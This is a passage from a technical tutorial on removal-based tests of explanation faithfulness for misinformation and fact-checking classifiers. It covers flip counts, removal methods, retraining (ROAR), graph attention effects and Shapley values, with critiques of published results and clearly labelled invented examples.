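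When a classifier returns only a label, you can use Flip@k, the smallest number of top-ranked pieces whose removal changes the label. Siwek and colleagues use this measure and keep the label unchanged when the probability is 0.5 or more. In the worked example, the probability is exactly 0.50 after two removals, so the label flips at the third. If a probability of exactly 0.50 counted as a flip, Flip@k would be two.

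*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) counts flips, or changed answers, in question answering. Its fact-removal score, FARM, removes the facts an explanation cites in order of their predicted relevance and counts how many of the model's answers change. It then does the same for the facts the explanation did not cite, and combines both counts into a score between 0 and 1. If the explanation is ideal and no fact repeats another, removing the first cited fact changes the answer, and removing uncited facts never does. The score therefore penalises an explanation both for citing facts that don't affect the answer and for leaving out facts that do.

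Counting flips ignores the size of each change. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, while a much larger fall from 0.90 to 0.51 does not. Borderline verdicts will therefore produce more flips than confident ones, even if the explanations are equally good, so it helps to report how confident the classifier was before any pieces were removed.

### Follow the verdict, even when it is wrong

Accuracy, the fourth output people use, depends on the correct label. This test ignores that label, so accuracy gives the wrong result when the classifier makes a mistake.

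Consider a post saying that the second vaccine dose can cause a day of fever. The claim is true, but the classifier labels it "misleading" with a probability of 0.70. The fact at the top of its explanation is false: "vaccine, never causes, fever". When you remove that fact, the probability of "misleading" falls to 0.30 (again with invented numbers). The explanation found the cause of the error, and the two ways of scoring it give opposite results:

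| Label you follow | Before removal | After removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict, "misleading" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The correct label, "not misleading" | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

The second score penalises the explanation for finding that cause.

A score based on the drop in accuracy over a dataset can rank a worse explanation method above a better one. Suppose a classifier with two labels gets 80 of 100 claims right. Explanation method A finds the decisive fact for all 100 verdicts, so removing its top fact flips every one. The 80 correct verdicts become wrong and the 20 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Method B finds the decisive fact only when the verdict is correct. Removing its top fact flips the 80 correct verdicts but leaves the 20 mistakes in place, so accuracy falls to 0%. Method B has the larger drop in accuracy, 80 points against 60, even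 though it missed the decisive fact for all 20 mistakes. Counting flipped verdicts instead ranks the methods correctly, with A at 100% and B at 80%.

The pieces must also be ranked by their contribution to the verdict. Attribution methods score the pieces for a particular output, which may not be the verdict's probability. According to Zaman and Belinkov, most earlier studies used the score of the top predicted label. They compared this with using the model's loss against the correct label, in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

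They measured faithfulness by consistency across languages instead of by removal. A multilingual model should give similar importance to matching words in a sentence and its translation, so they calculated how closely the importance scores correlated. The choice of output made little difference for most methods. For integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.24 or fell from 0.61 to 0.56, depending on how they combined the numbers for each word.

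Those effects are modest, but a wrong verdict could distort a removal test more. With two labels, anything that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. The facts that most support the correct label are then the ones that most oppose the verdict, so removing them will make the classifier more confident in its mistake.

With three labels, it is also important to record where the lost probability goes, because the cumulative loss doesn't show this. Suppose a verifier assigns 0.90 to "refutes", and this falls to 0.30 when you remove its evidence. If most of the lost probability goes to "not enough information", the verifier has responded sensibly to having less evidence. If it goes to "supports", the verifier may default to "supports" when nothing contradicts the claim, as RoBERTa seemed to do on FEVEROUS.

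### A comparison on fake news

In a March 2026 paper, Siwek and colleagues applied most of these measures to fake-news detection. They trained two small networks on the ISOT dataset, which contains 21,417 true articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. One was an LSTM, which reads an article word by word and carries information forward. The other was a convolutional network, or CNN, which looks for patterns in windows of five words. Both designs are old and far simpler than current language models.

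They ranked the words of each article with three methods. For each article, SHAP used 100 partly masked versions, LIME used about 1,000 altered versions, and integrated gradients used 32 to 50 points along its path. They then replaced the top words with a blank padding symbol and measured the effect. Their "completeness" is the same measure as comprehensiveness.

| Classifier | Ranking | Completeness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AOPC (higher is better) | Words to flip (fewer is better) | Seconds |
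|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.7 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.4 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.3 |
| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |
| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
| CNN | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |

Siwek and colleagues conclude that SHAP works best for the LSTM and integrated gradients for the CNN. They warn against comparing scores between the two networks, because the scores depend on the classifier as well as the explanation. That seems right. The CNN result is fairly clear within these measures, but the LSTM result is much weaker. LIME and integrated gradients differ by 0.001 on AOPC, and the paper gives no margins of error. It doesn't state the number of articles either, but all six flip averages are exact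 multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a sample of 60 or a multiple of it. The paper also gives no scores for removing words in random order, so we can't tell from the table whether any of the rankings is much better than chance.

The LSTM's completeness and AOPC are hard to reconcile. In the worked example, the drops grow as more facts are removed, so the final drop (0.60) is larger than the average (0.43). For the LSTM with LIME, the drop after removing the top words is 0.007, but the average drop is supposedly 0.440, more than sixty times as large. The LSTM's confidence might collapse after the first few removals and then recover, or the two measures might use different numbers of words, since the paper doesn't report how many were removed. The CNN shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

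Another possible problem is that the formulas use the probability of "true news" for every article, whatever the verdict. Suppose the classifier gives a fake article a 0.05 probability of being true, and removing the decisive words raises this to 0.60. The explanation is good, but the formula gives 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. A true article with an equally good explanation might give +0.55, and the two would average to zero. If Siwek and colleagues ran the formula as printed, this cancellation could explain why completeness is so low for the LSTM. But it should have lowered AOPC too, so it doesn't resolve the mismatch.

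It could also account for the LSTM's sufficiency scores, which are all within 0.01 of 0.5. If half the sampled articles are true and the LSTM very confidently labels any nearly blank article "fake", then keeping only the top words would give a score of about 1 for each true article and about 0 for each fake one. The average would be about 0.5 for any ranking, even a useless one. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

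Many removal tests also mix words that support the verdict with words that oppose it. For example, Siwek and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, although SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients give each word a positive or negative score depending on which label it pushes towards.

You can see the effect in a classifier so simple that its explanation is certainly correct. It starts at 0.60 for "misleading" and adds a fixed amount for each fact (invented numbers):

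- Fact A adds 0.30.
- Fact B subtracts 0.24.
- Fact C adds 0.10.

The probability is 0.76 with all three facts. Ranking them by absolute value gives the order A, B, C. Removing A lowers the probability to 0.46, and then removing B raises it to 0.70. The drops from 0.76 are 0.30 and 0.06, which average 0.18. Ranking only the supporting facts gives the order A, C. Removing them in turn lowers the probability to 0.46 and then 0.36, an average drop of 0.35. This score is nearly double the first, although the explanation's numbers are the same and exactly right in both cases.

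Supporting and opposing pieces are better tested separately. Removing the supporting pieces should lower the verdict's probability, and removing the opposing pieces should raise it. Attention scores like HC-COVID's can't be used to separate the two groups, because they don't show which label a triple favoured. An attention ranking may therefore get a low removal score partly because it has opposing triples near the top.

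The dataset limits what can be concluded about misinformation from the comparison. All the true articles came from Reuters, so a network could learn to recognise the outlet, as the models in Bašić and colleagues' study partly did. An article that the paper reproduces still contains the phrase "reuters has not edited the statements".

### Removal scores for graphs

Researchers who work on graphs use similar measures under other names. Fidelity plus corresponds to comprehensiveness, and fidelity minus to sufficiency.

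*Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) uses both for models that predict missing links in a knowledge graph, for example that a certain film came out in Argentina. Its explanations are paths, meaning chains of connected triples, and it also measures how the effect grows as more of the paths disappear. Its fidelity plus takes the absolute value of each change:

$$F_{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,p_i(\text{full graph}) - p_i(\text{graph without the explanation})\,\right|$$

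*N* is the number of predictions. The absolute value prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling, but it also rewards an explanation for citing evidence against the verdict. In the three-fact example, an explanation might cite B as the reason for the "misleading" verdict. Removing B raises the probability of that verdict from 0.76 to 1.00, and fidelity plus gives the explanation 0.24, the same score as if the probability had fallen by 0.24, whereas keeping the sign would show that B counted against the verdict.

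*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a label-based version of sufficiency. It keeps the top 10% of the graph, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and checks at each level whether the kept part alone produces the original prediction. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The 100% level can't separate good rankings from bad ones, because keeping the whole graph always produces the original prediction.

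Graph papers usually also report sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. If an explanation cites two of the DNA post's five facts, its sparsity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Reporting sparsity guards against explanations that score well on fidelity plus by citing everything.

*Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) applies these measures to misinformation. Its graph is a social-media thread, with posts as points and replies as links, so the removable pieces are posts or words instead of triples. The paper's method, CT-LRP, builds on layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's output score backwards through the network until each part of the input has a share. CT-LRP gives shares to individual words, and leaves out of the explanation any word that supports another label more strongly than the verdict.

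They define fidelity as the proportion of verdicts that change after the removal, and average it over several levels of sparsity. This makes it a cumulative loss with flips as the output. They tested three classifiers on three datasets, and compared CT-LRP with ordinary LRP at word level and with three methods that score whole posts:

| Classifier and dataset | CT-LRP | Word-level LRP | Best method for whole posts |
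|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN, Twitter | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.116 |
| EBGCN, Twitter | 0.674 | 0.380 | 0.041 |
| ClaHi-GAT, Twitter | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.120 |
| BiGCN, Weibo | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.084 |
| EBGCN, Weibo | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.036 |
| ClaHi-GAT, Weibo | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.105 |
| BiGCN, PHEME | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.010 |
| EBGCN, PHEME | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.017 |
| ClaHi-GAT, PHEME | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.001 |

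Chin and Lee report that CT-LRP's fidelity averages about 26% higher than word-level LRP's. Most of this gain comes from EBGCN on Twitter and BiGCN on PHEME. Without those two cases the average gain is around 5%, and in the first row word-level LRP does better. CT-LRP also has an advantage in this kind of test because, when a word supports more than one label, it removes the word, reruns the classifier and uses the result to decide whether to include the word in the explanation. Its explanations are therefore based partly on some of the same results that the test measures, much as LIME's are.

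The gap between words and posts is far larger, but it doesn't show that the post-level methods are bad at finding what matters. For BiGCN on Twitter, LRP's fidelity was 0.526 at the word level and 0.081 at the post level, although the same procedure produced the relevance scores. A word-level test can remove the most important words from every post in the thread, while a post-level test has to remove whole posts and leave the others intact. Likewise, for a misinformation classifier with retrieved evidence, scores from removing the top 20% of sentences would not be comparable with scores from removing the top 20% of documents.

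Chin and Lee also multiply fidelity by sparsity to get a single score, which can hide a trade-off between the two. For BiGCN on Twitter, CT-LRP and word-level LRP tie at 0.287 because CT-LRP flips fewer verdicts but cites fewer words. Someone who wants short explanations would prefer CT-LRP, but word-level LRP might be better for finding everything the classifier relied on.

It isn't entirely clear how much text they removed. By their definition, an explanation with a sparsity of 0.8 covers 20% of the words, so removing it should leave 80%. But their description of the experiment says they removed words until 20% remained. They probably followed the definition, because fidelity falls as sparsity rises in their results, as you would expect if higher sparsity meant removing less. The difference matters because almost any classifier might change its verdict after losing four-fifths of a thread,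 while a change after losing a well-chosen fifth is decent evidence for the explanation.

The PHEME results need extra caution because the classifiers were right only about 42% of the time, with four labels to choose from. The test is still valid, but the low accuracy may affect the flip rates. A classifier that gives the four labels similar probabilities could flip after a trivial change, and one that gives most threads the same label could keep it whatever you remove. Flip rates don't include the probability of each verdict before and after removal, which would help to tell these cases apart.

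## Choose how a piece is removed

Removing a fact means running the classifier on a different input. The probability of the original verdict may then fall because the information is gone, or because the new input is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Both causes can produce the same drop. Here are two classifiers that give the DNA post a 0.90 probability of being "misleading" (the numbers for the DNA post are invented throughout):

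| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| All five facts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "vaccine, no effect on, DNA" deleted | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same fact replaced with an unrelated one | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Only the droplets fact deleted | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Classifier A used the fact about DNA. Classifier B received exactly five facts for every claim in training, and it reacts to getting only four. Its probability barely changes when an unrelated fact replaces the top one, and deleting the irrelevant fact about droplets lowers it almost as much as deleting the top fact. If you only deleted the top fact, the two classifiers' explanations would look equally good.

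Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every test picture with an average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on pictures altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to recognise most pictures, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

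In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) dispute the usual way of stating this problem. They argue that, for one trained model, the change to the input is always the cause of a drop, and that asking what the model would have predicted if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

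They also object to strange inputs for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on an input unlike that data depends heavily on chance factors, such as the random numbers used to start training. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test how important a word is, you replace it with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Masks never appeared in this training, so the model's output for one is little evidence of what it learned. Another training run of classifier B might have given 0.85 instead of 0.60 for the same four facts.

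### What each kind of removal tests

There are six common options, and they answer different questions:

| Removal | What the classifier receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Four facts | Does the verdict change if the fact is missing? |
| Mask or padding | Four facts and a blank | Does it change if the fact is hidden but its place is kept? |
| Unrelated fact | Four facts and one of equal length about something else | Does it change if irrelevant content takes the fact's place? |
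| Counterfactual edit | Four facts and "vaccine, alters, DNA" | Does it change if the fact is reversed? |
| Fresh retrieval | Four facts and a newly retrieved one | Would the system reach this verdict if its knowledge base lacked the fact? |
| Retraining | Reduced inputs, given to a new classifier | Can a classifier learn to do without the fact? |

Deletion is the simplest method, and it works well if the classifier saw varying numbers of facts in training. Fact-checking classifiers with a "not enough information" label need more care, because someone had to construct the training examples for that label. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines how such evidence sets were built and what one can claim a verifier learned from them. If the builders made these examples by leaving evidence out, a short list of facts may be a cue for the label. Deleting a fact could then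 change the verdict by shortening the list, even though the classifier saw similar inputs in training.

Classifiers can also fail to detect missing evidence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, removed phrases and sentences from evidence while keeping the text fluent. They asked annotators whether each omission mattered, and tested whether three models of that period detected it. The models detected that evidence was missing in 63% of cases when a date was removed, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier was. In a removal test, a small drop after removing a modifier would correctly show that the model relied little on it, even though a careful human reader would have needed those words.

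The choice between masks, blanks and deletion matters. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on two tasks, classifying a sentence's sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each of five methods and compared accuracy, taking lower accuracy as a sign that a method produced stranger inputs. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask token or blocked the network's attention to the removed tokens. Deleting the tokens and closing the gap was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on sentiment, and replacing their numerical representations with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse for BERT on the same task.

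The fifth method used a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words, then averaged the classifier's predictions over the fillings. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. A fluent filling can contain a word that points to the wrong label, so the poor result may not mean the inputs looked strange.

Replacing a fact with an unrelated one carries a similar risk. It keeps the number of facts and the input length constant, which would have exposed classifier B. But if retrieval only returned facts about the claim's topic, "Paris, capital of, France" under a vaccine post would be unfamiliar to the classifier. "COVID-19, first identified in, 2019" looks more normal, but it might affect the verdict. Averaging over about ten replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them.

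Fresh retrieval gives the most natural input, since the system picks five facts in the usual way, but it tests the whole system instead of the classifier's use of the facts it had. Retrieval might replace the removed fact with "vaccine, does not alter, genome", and the probability might stay at 0.90 even though the original fact had been decisive. Someone who wants to retire a fact from the knowledge base needs this test, but it is a poor way to find out what produced an earlier verdict.

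### Counterfactual edits

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, point out that deletion can be ambiguous. If two reviews differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, deleting that word makes them identical, and the classifier has to give them the same label. A test that counts label changes will therefore fail one of the two explanations that cite the last word, even if that word decided both original labels.

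Their solution is to edit the cited features and look for the smallest edit that flips the label. An explanation scores well if its features often allow a flip and if small edits are enough:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{share of labels that flip}}{\text{average size of the edit}}$$

They tested this on logistic regression, whose weights are readable. They ranked six explanation methods, including random choice and the model's own weights, by how many of the truly important features each one found, then checked which evaluation scores reproduced that ranking.

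On census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, edits reproduced the correct order of the methods exactly, while comprehensiveness with deletion put LIME fourth instead of second. On movie reviews, edits put one of the fifteen pairs of methods in the wrong order and deletion put two. Masking gave the same order as deletion, which is unsurprising because Ge and colleagues "deleted" a word by setting its representation to zero, which is close to masking it.

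The advantage on movie reviews therefore amounts to a single pair. The use of logistic regression also limits what we can learn from the study about strange inputs. Logistic regression adds up the contribution of each feature separately, so it can't react to an unfamiliar combination of features the way a neural network can.

Editing a fact removes it but also adds new information. Suppose deleting "vaccine, no effect on, DNA" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, while changing it to "vaccine, alters, DNA" lowers it to 0.20. The original fact had little effect on the classifier's output, but a contradictory one has a large effect. Only the deletion result is evidence about whether the fact produced the verdict, though the edit can show whether the classifier uses this part of its input at all.

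### Retraining tests a different model

Hooker and colleagues called their method ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test picture, they replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important, then trained five new networks from scratch at each level and measured their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced, even though the new networks were trained on altered pictures.

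The test covered 18 ranking methods on three image datasets. The basic methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the retrained network isn't the one the ranking was supposed to explain. They reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy stays level, the inputs were either useless to it or redundant.

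The second half of that reply is a problem for testing faithfulness. Suppose a classifier labels posts misleading because of their capital letters, and its explanation correctly cites the capitals. If you convert all the posts to lower case and retrain, the new classifier may learn to use the facts instead and do just as well. The explanation would then score zero, even though it was correct about the original classifier.

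Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has this problem too. The data had 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model, then removed the features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly. Retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed, which the researchers count as a success for retraining.

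But the formula for the data adds the same random disturbance, at different strengths, to all 16 features. A linear model fitted by least squares, as the original was, will generally use the 12 signal-free features to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on the 12 features, and its fall in accuracy was a correct result. The retrained models could do about as well without them because they had learned to cancel the disturbance using the remaining four. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly distinguishes removal without retraining, which measures a particular model, from ROAR, which is more informative about which features matter in the dataset.

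A ranking's ROAR score can improve while the ranking loses information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred maps of pixel importance with filters that had no access to the picture or the network. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 74 with another. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to avoid some of its biases.

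The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. A blurred map removes connected patches, which take away more of an object than scattered pixels do. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% if they formed one rectangle. They tested only images, and a list of facts has no comparable shape. Evidence documents might have one, since deleting a whole paragraph could do more damage than deleting the same number of words throughout the text.

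### When the knowledge is in the training data

Some models have no removable facts in their input. A knowledge graph completion model, for example, learns numerical representations of entities and relations from training triples and then predicts missing triples. To remove a triple, you have to take it out of the training data and retrain the model.

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, compared explanation algorithms in this way. They chose 50 predictions that the model had ranked first among all candidates, removed the triples that each algorithm cited, and retrained the model:

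| Algorithm | Triples removed, on average | Average fall in rank | Predictions still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 96% |

Even after Kelpie had removed about four triples for each prediction, 72% of the predictions still ranked first. The algorithms may have cited the wrong triples, or the graph may have supported the same predictions in other ways.

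Some of the differences are tiny. Data Poisoning beats the one-triple version of Kelpie on the average fall in rank, 0.30 to 0.28, but over 50 predictions that is a total of 15 places against 14. Kelpie is ahead by one on the number of predictions still ranked first. CRIAGE's average comes mostly from a single prediction that fell a long way. Retraining can change some ranks even when nothing has been removed, so it would help to retrain once on the full data for comparison. Lonardi and colleagues also recommend reporting an explanation's length next to its effect, since Kelpie's best result took nearly four times as many triples.

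Retraining for every claim takes a lot of computation. In *eXpath*, Sun, Shi and Tong (2024) instead delete the cited triples for a whole batch of predictions and retrain once. This works if removing one explanation rarely affects the other predictions. They consider this a reasonable assumption for small batches without shared entities. Such a batch would be hard to put together in a COVID-19 graph, where a large share of the triples probably involve the vaccine or the virus.

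### Prepare the classifier for missing pieces

Hase and colleagues' solution, which they call counterfactual training, is to train the classifier on incomplete inputs from the beginning. They add a second copy of every training example, keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, and leave the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing tokens. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods.

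With this approach, you test the same model you use, but it only helps if you control the training. If you apply it to a copy of somebody else's classifier, you are again testing a different model.

On FEVER, where words were removed from the evidence but never from the claim, counterfactual training lowered comprehensiveness by between 23% and 43% for all eight ways of finding an explanation. A good part of the score under ordinary training may therefore have come from how strange the inputs looked with words missing.

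The ranking of the methods changed much less. The paper's own search method stayed first, with 37.7 points for ordinary models and 24.1 for the others, and LIME stayed second, with 33.9 and 22.1. Integrated gradients rose from last place to sixth, but its margins of error overlap with those of its neighbours. On this dataset, a model's familiarity with gaps strongly affected the scores but not the main conclusions about which method was better.

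Keeping the label unchanged has a drawback for fact-checking that Hase and colleagues don't discuss. If a classifier has to answer "refutes" when most of the evidence is missing, training rewards it for guessing from the wording of the claim. Atanasova and colleagues' approach might suit this task better. They added evidence with omissions to the training data to teach models to recognise when too little was left. This raised F1 by up to 17.8 points for recognising sufficient evidence and by up to 2.6 points for fact-checking.

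### Two problems with graphs

Graph classifiers like HC-COVID add two complications. The equations here are simplified, but they follow the standard design for such networks.

Before a graph network classifies anything, it usually updates each entity with information from its neighbours. This is called message passing. If *h_v* is the numerical representation of entity *v*, and *N(v)* is the set of entities that share a triple with it, one round looks like this:

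$$h_v^{\text{new}} = h_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u$$

A real network learns its own weights instead of using ½ everywhere, and each representation is a list of numbers. One number per entity is enough to show the problem. Take only the triples "mRNA, does not enter, cell nucleus" and "cell nucleus, contains, DNA", and start with mRNA at 1 and the other two entities at 0:

| Entity | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
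|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Cell nucleus | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DNA | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After two rounds of message passing, information from mRNA has reached DNA, although no triple connects them directly. If you then remove the first triple from the list that the classifier reads, the second triple's entities still have the values 1 and 0.25. If you had removed the first triple before message passing, both values would be 0. Removing a triple late leaves some of its information in the other representations, so the resulting drop will usually understate how much the classifier relied on it. Removing the triple from the graph first and then recomputing every representation avoids this problem.

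Even then, the starting values for "mRNA" and "cell nucleus" may still reflect the triple if the network learned them while the triple was in the graph. Only retraining would remove that influence.

The other complication comes from attention. HC-COVID adds the triples to the claim in proportion to their attention scores, and networks normally scale such scores so that they add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

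Here *s_i* is the raw score of triple *i* and *α_i* is its weight. When you remove triple 1, its term disappears from the sum, and the weight of every other triple *j* grows:

$$\alpha_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_1}$$

Suppose the five facts about the DNA post have weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. When the first fact is removed, the second fact's weight rises to 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42, more than the first one had. The measured drop therefore combines the loss of one fact with an increase in the weights of the other four.

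Suppose each fact adds its weight times its strength to the log-odds of "misleading", and the strengths are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0. The total is 2.22, which gives a probability of 0.90. If the first fact is removed and the other weights stay as they were, the total falls to 1.02 and the probability to 0.73. If the other weights are rescaled, the total is 1.02 / 0.60 = 1.70 and the probability falls only to 0.85, so rescaling hides about two-thirds of the drop. If the remaining facts had opposed the verdict, rescaling would have made the drop larger.

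Both versions are valid and worth recording. Rescaled weights give the output that the classifier would produce without the fact. Frozen weights isolate what the fact contributed to the original run. However, the frozen weights add up to only 0.60, which never happens in normal use, so the next layer may receive input unlike what it normally receives.

When only one fact is left, its rescaled weight is 1 no matter how irrelevant it is, so the fact about droplets could suddenly get all the attention. When no facts are left, the formula divides zero by zero, so you need a neutral placeholder, and the final drop depends partly on which one you pick.

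### Use at least two removal methods

Every removal method influences the test's result. This is also true of infidelity, a measure that compares the change in output an explanation predicts with the change that occurs. Its definition, given in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), includes the range of alterations the tester has chosen to make. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers satellite and aerial images, warns that removal scores need a carefully chosen replacement value. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats its faithfulness scores as valid only for the image alterations it used.

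A practical response is to repeat the test with a different kind of removal:

1. Remove random pieces with each method you are considering, and measure how far accuracy falls. Prefer the methods that do the least damage, but don't rule out a realistic replacement on this basis alone, because it may have added misleading content.
2. Choose two methods that differ in kind, such as deletion and replacement with unrelated facts. Deletion and masking are often too similar for their agreement to mean much.
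3. Use the same claims, the same rankings and the same number of removals for both. For a graph, remove the triples before message passing.
4. Report the two sets of scores separately. An average would hide any disagreement.
5. State which comparisons between explanations come out the same way under both methods.

Here is an invented result for three ways of ranking the same facts, with the cumulative loss averaged over many claims:

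| Ranking | Deletion | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Attention and LIME both do better than gradients whether you delete the facts or replace them, but how they compare with each other depends on the removal method. This may be because attention tends to rank long facts first. Deleting its top facts would then shorten the input more, and replacing them with text of equal length would remove that advantage. You could check this by comparing the lengths of each ranking's top facts.

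## Handle pieces that repeat or depend on one another

In the worked example, removing "vaccine, no effect on, DNA" lowers the probability of "misleading" from 0.90 to 0.80. Suppose removing only "mRNA, does not enter, cell nucleus" lowers it from 0.90 to 0.82 (the numbers for the DNA post are still invented). With drops of 0.10 and 0.08, each fact seems to have a minor influence, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.40, to 0.50.

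Two facts are redundant when either is nearly enough on its own to support the verdict, so removing one changes little while the other remains. Redundancy is common in retrieved knowledge because a search for one claim tends to return several pieces with much the same content.

Two unrelated facts can also look redundant if the classifier is close to certain. Suppose each fact adds 3 to the log-odds of a verdict, starting from 0. The probability is 0.998 with both facts, 0.953 with one and 0.50 with neither, so removing one lowers it by less than 0.05 and removing both lowers it by 0.50. In log-odds the apparent redundancy disappears, because removing either fact lowers the total by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6. In the DNA example, using log-odds only reduces the apparent redundancy. Removing the facts separately lowers the log-odds by 0.81 and 0.68, while removing both lowers them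 by 2.20, so most of that redundancy is real.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the joint drop between the pieces. You remove the pieces in every possible order, record how much the probability falls when each one goes, and average. With two facts there are only two orders:

| Order of removal | Drop when the DNA fact goes | Drop when the mRNA fact goes |
|---|---|---|
| DNA fact, then mRNA fact | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
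| mRNA fact, then DNA fact | 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The averages add up to 0.40, the whole joint drop. The other three facts stay present throughout this calculation. To score all five, you would include those three in the orders too, and the values would add up to 0.60, the drop after removing everything.

For *n* pieces, the general formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[p(S \cup \{i\}) - p(S)\big]$$

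*N* is the full set of pieces, *S* is a subset without piece *i*, and *p(S)* is the verdict's probability when the classifier receives only the pieces in *S*. The fraction is the share of removal orders in which exactly the pieces in *S* remain right after piece *i* is removed.

The number of runs doubles with each added piece, because the formula needs one run for every subset. Five pieces need 32 runs, ten need 1,024 and twenty need over a million. For longer lists, SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Bussotti and colleagues used 500 samples per explanation, which took a few seconds with RoBERTa. The larger verifiers needed tens of seconds even with fewer samples. With eight pieces or fewer, there are at most 256 subsets, so an exact calculation needs fewer runs than 500 distinct samples would.

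Some shortcuts rely on assumptions that fail when pieces repeat one another. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for the documents that a language model receives from a search. One step assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

*MaxShapley* (2025) accounts for overlap between sources in its calculation. A language model splits an answer into key points, and each source gets a score for how well it supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of the best scores for each point, so a second source that supports the same point equally well adds nothing. Exact Shapley values therefore take little computation. Because the method never reruns the system that wrote the answer, it can show which sources support the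 answer, but you would still need to remove sources to find out which ones affected it.

### Facts that matter only together

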